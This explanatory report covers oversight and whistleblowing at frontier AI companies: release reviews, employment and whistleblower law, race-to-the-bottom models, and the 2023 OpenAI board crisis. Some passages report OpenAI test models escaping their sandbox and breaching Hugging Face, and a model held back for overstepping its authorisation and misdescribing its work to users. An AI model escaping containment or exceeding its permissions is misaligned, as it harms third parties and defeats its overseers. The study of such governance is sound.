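# Oversight, Competition and Retaliation at AI Companies

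## Oversight, dissent and retaliation in an AI company

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete to release new models, but they also employ people whose work can delay a release, such as researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour and directors who oversee the executives. Outside the companies, independent testers, campaigners, legislators and state prosecutors try to do some of the same checking.

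Since 2023, several insiders at AI companies have objected to their company's conduct and then resigned or lost their jobs. Some allege retaliation, meaning the company harmed them because they objected, reported or investigated. The company usually gives another reason for its actions. To judge such a dispute, a reader needs to know how a model gets from training to public release, what a US employer may lawfully do to an employee, and which warnings the law protects.

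### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a model into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to keep it away from the internet and other systems. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. External deployment opens it to customers and the public. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

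Objections can start in the first stage, and they matter more there than they used to. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A review limited to product launches would not have covered that test. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favor whatever scores well. The staff who run the training, build the sandboxes and watch the logs are almost the only people who know enough to object at this stage.

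Safety testing overlaps with training and continues up to release. Testers give the model harmful requests and record whether it refuses. In red-teaming, they try to defeat its safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play or repeated questions. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that most of this work still happens inside the companies. A tester may object that a result shows a danger, or that a clean result means little because the testers had too little time or the tests were too weak.

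The release review is the internal process for deciding whether a model may be deployed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. It can advise release, or ask for more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership may accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless further safeguards reduce it. OpenAI itself judges whether the risk is acceptable.

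Such reviews sometimes stop a model. In September 2026 OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it described its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In that case the head of safety and the company's leadership agreed. A safety researcher whom the leadership overrules has no veto under the published procedure, and can only keep arguing, go to the board committee or take the concern outside the company.

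Third-party assessors are outside organisations that a company allows to test its models or investigate its incidents. Their place in the process is less secure than that of staff. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, which leaves the choice with the company. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. An assessor with that access can find a problem and write it up, but also wants the company's cooperation next time. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to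 halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Governments vary in what they can do. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' voluntary cooperation, and it states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. In California, an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November 2026 that state officials gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, which would require new legislation.

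After deployment, a company can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, and staff or assessors who investigate an incident may press it to do so. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), others can copy them, and no one can reliably recall the copies.

### What an employee has to lose

Everyone inside the company who might object at these points depends on it for a job. In every US state except Montana, the law presumes that employment is "at will", meaning that the employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason, and the employee may leave just as freely. Justia's *At-Will Employment & Relevant Legal Implications* notes that in most other countries an employer needs a cause. A contract can override the at-will rule but seldom does. According to Open Casebook's *The At-Will Rule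 and Its Exceptions*, many employees do not realise that the rule applies to them, partly because employers rarely fire people who perform well. A dismissed employee therefore has no claim based on unfairness alone and must find a specific law or contract term that the employer broke. Whistleblower statutes are among the few laws that might apply.

AI companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights tied to the value of shares. Employees earn this equity in portions over several years, and each portion is called vested once it is earned. Someone who resigns ordinarily keeps the vested portions and gives up the rest, so a threat to vested equity is a threat to take back past pay. The sums can be very large. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI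 in 2024, at nearly $2 million.

Two kinds of agreement limit what employees may say, often even after they leave. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to reveal confidential information, such as the test results of an unreleased model. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even when it reveals nothing confidential. A former employee who tells an interviewer that the company's published safety report is weak would break the second kind of agreement but not the first. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* reports that OpenAI's exit paperwork contained both until 2024, and would have barred departing employees from criticising the company for life. OpenAI apologised when the terms became public and promised to drop them.

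Non-disclosure agreements legitimately protect research that competitors would like to have. They can also protect the public, since a detailed account of how to get weapons advice out of a model is itself dangerous. But when an agreement is so broad that an employee cannot tell whether it covers a safety concern, the employee has good reason to keep quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists fear of breaching non-disclosure agreements among the reasons staff may hold back even from reviewers the company has brought in. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against a genuine whistleblower, but the employee finds out whether a court will do so only after the company has sued.

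### What counts as whistleblowing

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The law protects only some of these reports, known as protected disclosures, depending on their content, who receives them and what the reporter reasonably believes.

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code (2024) has been the most important statute for frontier developers' staff, because most of these companies have their headquarters in California. It protects employees who report a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. They must report to a government or law enforcement agency, a public body holding an inquiry, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Reports to journalists are not covered. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe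 that the information reveals a violation, so they do not lose protection for an honest and reasonable mistake. Some other statutes protect only reports to Congress or an inspector general, and some protect public statements, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds.

A hypothetical case helps distinguish whistleblowing from similar acts. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer in California maintains the sandbox where the company will test its next model. She works out that a model skilled at finding software flaws could probably escape through the channel the sandbox uses to fetch software updates. The test starts on Monday, and closing the channel would take three weeks.

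If she tells her manager and argues for a delay, she is doing her job, and most safety disputes begin and end as internal arguments like this. Section 1102.5 can cover a report to a manager, even one made as part of the employee's duties, but only if it concerns a violation of law. If she writes to a state agency, she is a whistleblower in the ordinary sense. If she sends the sandbox's design to a reporter, that is a leak, an unauthorised release of confidential material, and the company could treat it as a breach of contract however good her reasons were. Leaking is also a common ground for dismissal. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

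Finally, she could resign and say why. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future, more powerful AI, did so in May 2024, complaining that safety had given way to "shiny products". Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone within the decade. She can resign publicly without revealing any secrets, and the company can no longer fire her, though it can still sue her over a contract.

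### Dangers that no law forbids

Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers through separate laws on particular industries and subjects rather than a single federal statute. *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service report, counted at least 18 of these laws. Railway workers and food-processing workers each have their own. No such law is specific to technology workers, though general laws on workplace safety or corporate fraud may protect them in some cases.

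Many of these protections, and most of those in state law, apply only to reports of illegal acts. The usual justification, as LawAI explains it, is that employers are normally free to choose whom they employ, but the public's interest in having laws enforced is strong enough to override that freedom. Illegality also gives courts a definite standard, whereas people can disagree in good faith about what is dangerous. Companies also reasonably worry that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a rival could hire away an employee, obtain trade secrets from them and claim that the disclosure was a warning.

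The restriction does limited harm in an industry with detailed safety rules, because a worker who sees something dangerous can often cite a rule against it. AI has few such rules, and law tends to lag behind new technology. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service that started in 1999. Courts were still settling the legality of its successors in 2005.

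The engineer's case falls into this gap. A weak sandbox may break no law until the model escapes and enters someone else's computers. Bullock and Arnold, discussing a similar hypothetical, allow that after a disaster a prosecutor might stretch some broad criminal statute to fit, but the engineer has to decide whether to report the problem before a disaster happens. If she writes to the state agency and the company fires her, her claim under Section 1102.5 depends on whether she had reasonable cause to think that the company was violating some statute or rule. She could also argue that the dismissal violates public policy, but judges have developed that doctrine case by case, and even lawyers find the outcome hard to predict.

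She faces a second difficulty if her report contains trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only when they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If there is no violation, she may have no protection against losing her job or being sued. Sayidali and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Hugging Face breach and conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the breach and warned a government body.

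The gap has exceptions. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety whether or not anyone has broken a law, and Illinois gives private employees similar protection if they act in good faith. New York's law also covers dangers to public health and safety (AIWI, *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide*, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state exception, but they overlook Illinois. California has since passed SB 53, which protects some warnings from frontier developers' staff, but only about risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A flaw that might let a model into one company's servers would probably not meet that threshold.

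The engineer would do better under the "substantial and specific" standard because she can name the flaw, the test and the date. A colleague who fears that AI in general will become uncontrollable some years from now probably would not. Bullock and Arnold accept that a law with this wording would not protect highly speculative warnings.

### Why retaliation is hard to identify

Even where the law protects a report, the employee has to show that the harm that followed was connected to it. An employer can retaliate by dismissing, demoting or suspending someone, opening an investigation to discredit them, or suing them for defamation. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that US laws generally let an employee challenge a punishment that results from a retaliatory investigation, but not the investigation itself.

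A company can have mixed motives for firing a dissenter. Suppose the engineer, while pressing her case, sent part of the sandbox's design to an outside assessor without clearance, and the company then fired her for mishandling confidential information. The breach might be the whole reason. It might be a pretext, if her managers had ignored the same breach by other people. Or her objections might have already made her firing likely, and the breach settled it. To find out which, an outsider would have to learn who made the decision, what they knew of her objections and how the company had treated comparable cases. Nearly all of that evidence is in the company's files and the memories of current employees.

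Employers have ordinary reasons not to explain a dismissal publicly. Personnel records contain private information about the dismissed person and colleagues, and a public accusation may lead to a lawsuit. An employer with something to hide would be just as quiet, so an outsider can infer very little from the silence.

Two disputes at OpenAI in 2026 show how hard it is to establish whether a firing was retaliation. In January the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, concede that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They say the company punished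 them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI's statement added that it generally keeps individual employment matters private (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the reason only orally and without details (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

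A lawsuit can make some of the evidence public, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and require managers to testify under oath. Statutes differ in how much the employee must then prove. Until that evidence comes out, colleagues deciding whether to object themselves have only the two public accounts to rely on.

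## Why it is costly to delay a release or to object to one

A company that delays a release gives its competitors time to overtake it, and an employee who argues for the delay risks losing their job and a large amount of future pay. These incentives can lead even people who want a safe outcome to take less care or keep quiet.

### The race between companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the company's problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions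 the losers took.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.8, the chance that the AI works, so the team gains 0.008. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut. The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until they reach s = 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and both teams are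 worse off than if they had stayed at 0.8.

The general result for this case is s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams and s cannot exceed 1. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team would have won only a fifth of the time, so it counts only a fifth of the added danger as its own cost. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

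| What the teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Everybody's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how far apart the teams are increases the risk, because the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is almost none when the second team is close behind. A developer that is far ahead could give the engineer in the earlier example three weeks to repair the sandbox and still be ahead, but a developer with a one-week lead could not. The risk is lower when µ is high, meaning that skill matters more than cutting corners.

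The model is too simple for these percentages to be forecasts. It has one race and one winner, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and several can profit at once. It leaves out governments, customers and agreements between teams, and it treats each team as a single decision-maker with no staff who might refuse. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also makes a disaster equally bad for every team. A smaller accident might ruin only the company that caused it, which would give that company more reason to be careful.

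Some later work reaches different conclusions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back, presumably because neither can check that the other is holding back too. This finding is nearly the reverse of the 2013 result about information. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries could choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind turned to the unsafe option.

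Company leaders say they feel this pressure. In July 2026 senior figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that society might need more time to deal with the risks but that competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone (Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*). There is less evidence that the pressure has changed particular decisions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that September, said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what it would do as competition intensified, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while facing the same competition.

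### What one employee risks

The employee who notices a danger has interests of her own. The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. A researcher earns $300,000 a year and holds $2 million in shares that have not yet vested. She thinks the next model needs another month of testing, and her manager disagrees. If she takes the matter to the board and the company dismisses her, she loses:

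- $2 million in unvested shares
- $150,000 in salary during six months without work
- $100,000 in legal fees
- $250,000 in lower pay over the following years

That comes to $2.5 million. She puts the chance of dismissal at 20%, so objecting costs her $500,000 on average. She puts the chance that her objection delays the release at 5%.

On these numbers, she should object only if the delay is worth at least $10 million to her personally ($500,000 divided by 0.05). She bears the whole cost of objecting, but almost all of the benefit goes to the public. Suppose the untested model has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage that the extra month would prevent. The delay is then worth $50 million to the public, and a 5% chance of getting it is worth $2.5 million, five times what the objection costs her.

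Companies and legislators can change most of these figures. A law that halved the employee's risk of dismissal would halve the $10 million threshold, and so would a review process that doubled her chance of persuading someone. A contract can raise the threshold, as OpenAI's exit terms did until 2024 by also putting vested shares at risk.

The researcher has less reason to object if a colleague could do it instead. Suppose she values the delay at $20 million. Her objection is now worth $1 million to her and still costs her $500,000, so she would speak up if she were the only one who knew. But if a colleague knows the same facts and values the delay as much, she does better to let the colleague speak, because she then gets the benefit for free. The colleague would likewise prefer that she speak.

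Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each of n people independently stays silent with probability q. In equilibrium, the chance that all of a person's colleagues stay silent, which is q to the power n − 1, must equal the ratio of cost to benefit, here one half. With two people, q is 0.5 and the chance that nobody speaks is 25%. With ten people, q rises to about 0.93 and the chance that nobody speaks is 46%. So a warning may be less likely when a whole team can see a danger than when only two people know about it.

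This calculation assumes that one objection does as much good as several. In practice, a group is more persuasive and harder to punish, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 when they threatened to leave together over the chief executive's removal. But someone has to object first, and being part of a group mostly helps those who join later.

The events of September 2026 fit this pattern. Within hours of Coxon's posts, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Another Anthropic researcher and three from Google DeepMind then left (Punto Informatico, *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato*). They may not have been following Coxon's example, since that summer's escapes from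 test environments had given them all the same reason for alarm.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work.

An AI company's employee can also stay silent, which carries no risk for the employee but changes nothing. An internal objection is the least risky form of voice and reaches the people who can delay the release, but they can ignore it. A report to an authority reaches someone outside the company's control, but it helps only if the authority has the power and expertise to act, which in AI it often does not. A leak reaches the public quickly but gives the company a clear reason to dismiss the employee.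 A quiet resignation protects the employee's conscience and future references but leaves outsiders uninformed. Someone who resigns and publishes the reasons combines exit with voice, but can do it only once.

Hirschman warned that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation loses its most determined critics. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike resigned in May, as did the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who led the same team. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more researchers had gone by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Their successors might be just as careful but would have less standing to oppose a launch.

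David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, described the same choice. Robinson could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but the team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had little time for anything larger (Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*). Robinson concluded that some of the pressure for change would have to come from outside. If this account is right, the pace of releases makes it harder for employees to push for change, even when nobody punishes them for trying.

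### What public resignations have changed

Leike's complaint about "shiny products" was unusually direct for someone so senior (Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). It drew attention to OpenAI's safety work, but it is hard to find a release that it delayed. OpenAI backed down on its exit agreements that month, after other people had made the terms public. Leike went to work for Anthropic, so the clearest effect was that OpenAI lost an experienced researcher to a competitor.

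Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, was one of two researchers who resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Sharma wrote in a two-page letter of having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. The letter did not name a decision that Sharma opposed, so Anthropic had nothing specific to answer or correct.

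Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to the arrival of advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig argued in the New York Times that the income would give the company strong reasons to break its own rules later. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) expressed doubt that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" before disappearing would slow anything down. That criticism fits Sharma's letter better than Hitzig's article, which objected to a specific decision and made a prediction outsiders can check.

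Robinson left OpenAI in the week before publishing an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. The essay argued that AI developers should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slower planning. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its real-time monitoring. The essay added a firsthand account of the release process, but it came after OpenAI had announced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, according to the timeline in Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, and after Altman had promised evaluators more access.

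The resignation that most plausibly changed something came from outside the safety teams. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, and left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any shares would have vested. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited them while promising a bill to pause AI development (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development and gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026).

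The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but Amodei had already signed the July statement on pacing and wrote of becoming convinced "over the last few months". The essay, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, also discussed the Hugging Face breach at length. Coxon may have brought forward an announcement that Anthropic was already considering.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

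Researchers have studied whistleblowers in other industries for much longer. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, discarded small companies and weak cases, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than the outside auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator (7%). Dyck and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that an employee often learns of a fraud through ordinary work, while an outsider has to look for it.

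Of the 17 employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 14 (82%) said that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. The percentage is often cited without the number of people it covers. It is based on the employees' allegations and excludes whistleblowers who stayed anonymous, as they did in 45% of the cases.

Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues over fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where such suits are common, and 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in their sample collected $46.7 million on average. But they found no sign that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led more employees to come forward.

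*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested the effect of awards more directly, using over 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. It compared parts of the country where three appeals-court decisions had raised the likely awards with parts where they had not. Where awards rose, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits, and the Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5% longer. The share of cases that settled also rose, which counts against the fear that larger awards mainly attract baseless claims. Employees did not become less likely to raise the problem internally first.

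The same work gives a less bleak picture of what happens to whistleblowers afterwards. More than a third of employee whistleblowers said the company had fired them, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. But among 89 people whose careers Dey and colleagues could trace, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52% moved to a job at least as good as their old one. Compared with similar colleagues at the same company, whistleblowers had incomes 7.3% to 8.6% lower over the next ten years, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They could expect an award of about $140,000. The income figures are based on the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so they may miss losses that did not force anyone to move.

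Everyone in that sample had filed a lawsuit. Retaliation looks rarer among people who report problems of any kind at work. In a 2011 survey of US workers summarised by the CFA Institute, 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said they faced retaliation. Still, 46% of those who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

The finding about access to information probably applies best to AI companies, since few outsiders can see a model before its release. The findings about money apply less well. A False Claims Act award is a share of the money the government recovers from a fraud, so there is no award when a company builds a dangerous model without breaking a law or defrauding an agency. An expected award of $140,000 would also do little for a researcher with $2 million in unvested shares. And a fraud leaves records, whereas a safety researcher is often warning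 about something that might happen, which is harder to prove and easier to dismiss as one person's opinion.

The fraud research is also relevant to third-party assessors. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose that client and gained no significant number of new ones. Yet the auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The scandals themselves may have made auditors more careful, so the standard may not explain the whole increase. But a firm duty to look for problems and report them might help AI assessors more than promises of access.

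### Pressures in the other direction

Recklessness can hurt a company too. Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, and the analyst Carolina Milanesi said before its stock-market listing that "safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for" (TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). In September 2026 Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public, given everything happening with safety. A bad reputation presumably also puts off some customers and recruits, though it is hard to say how many. But reputation is a limited safeguard because it suffers only from dangers that people hear about, so a company that depends on looking safe also has a reason to keep an embarrassing warning private.

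Skilled staff have some power because they are scarce and competitors want to hire them. If a rival offered the researcher in the illustrative example new shares to replace the $2 million, dismissal would cost her $500,000 instead of $2.5 million, and a delay worth only $2 million to her would be enough to make her object. A company that knows this has more reason to listen to her. But the offer is worth less if every likely employer is in the same race, or if rivals avoid people with a reputation for causing trouble.

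Leaving a company to start a more careful one does not necessarily slow anyone down either. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that they intended to be more careful. In the race model, an extra team usually raises the chance of disaster unless it also makes the other teams less hostile or more cautious. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, thought that Anthropic's efforts were sincere but that it had been drawn into the race anyway.

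## The OpenAI board's removal of its chief executive in November 2023

When OpenAI first sought billions of dollars from investors, in 2019, it tried to protect itself from commercial pressure through its legal structure. A nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving.

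### What the board controlled

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed far more money for computing than it expected to raise from donations, so it created what it called a "capped-profit" company under the charity's control. The first investors' returns were limited to 100 times what they put in (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the charity would receive anything beyond that.

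Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), an investment vehicle for OpenAI, warned members that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to try.

Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, explained how the charity kept control. It owned a small company that managed both of the main for-profit entities, so Microsoft could own 49% of one of them and still have no vote on who ran it. The directors owed their legal duties of loyalty and care to the charity and its purposes. They had no duty to protect investors' profits. (OpenAI has since changed this arrangement. In October 2025 the for-profit side became a public benefit corporation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.)

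The 2019 rules also allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes in the company, and barred those with stakes from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Three directors left during 2023, leaving six on the board. Three of the six worked for the company: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University policy centre. The bylaws let a majority remove a director in writing, without a meeting or warning. The three independent directors could therefore do so in secret if Sutskever gave them a fourth vote.

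### The five days

On Friday, November 17, those four directors removed Altman, who learned of it on a video call minutes beforehand. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had found him "not consistently candid" with it, which hindered its ability to do its job. The announcement gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. Fortune (2023) reported that the board had not consulted the company's largest investors.

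Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The directors then appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch.

By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and was prepared to hire their colleagues too. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

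Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

The two sides reached a deal on November 21. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. When OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on November 29, Altman told staff that the company had not lost any employees. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

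The old directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an independent investigation. He regained his board seat in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

### The reasons the directors gave

Toner wrote soon afterwards that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and she denied that the directors had wanted to slow its work. In May 2024 she said that Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to Toner, two executives had also described "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied supporting screenshots.

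Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the November statement accurately described the board's decision and reasons, and that a breakdown of trust led to the removal. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the board had acted within its legal discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

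The summary does not settle whether Altman misled the board. The review found that the statement accurately gave the directors' reasons, but those reasons could still have been mistaken. Taylor told reporters that the review also found the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell which of Toner's examples WilmerHale examined or what it concluded about them. The two directors who commissioned the review joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back, which is a reason to want more than a summary, though it does not show that they influenced the result.

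The finding about product safety and Toner's account can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The directors said they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, some of which was about safety, but they were not trying to stop a particular release. A board that receives false information about safety processes cannot judge whether a release is safe, even if it knows of no specific danger.

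### What the lawsuit brought out

Much of the later evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a charity that they then turned into a business. By then he owned a competitor, xAI. His lawyers used the events of November 2023 to attack Altman's honesty.

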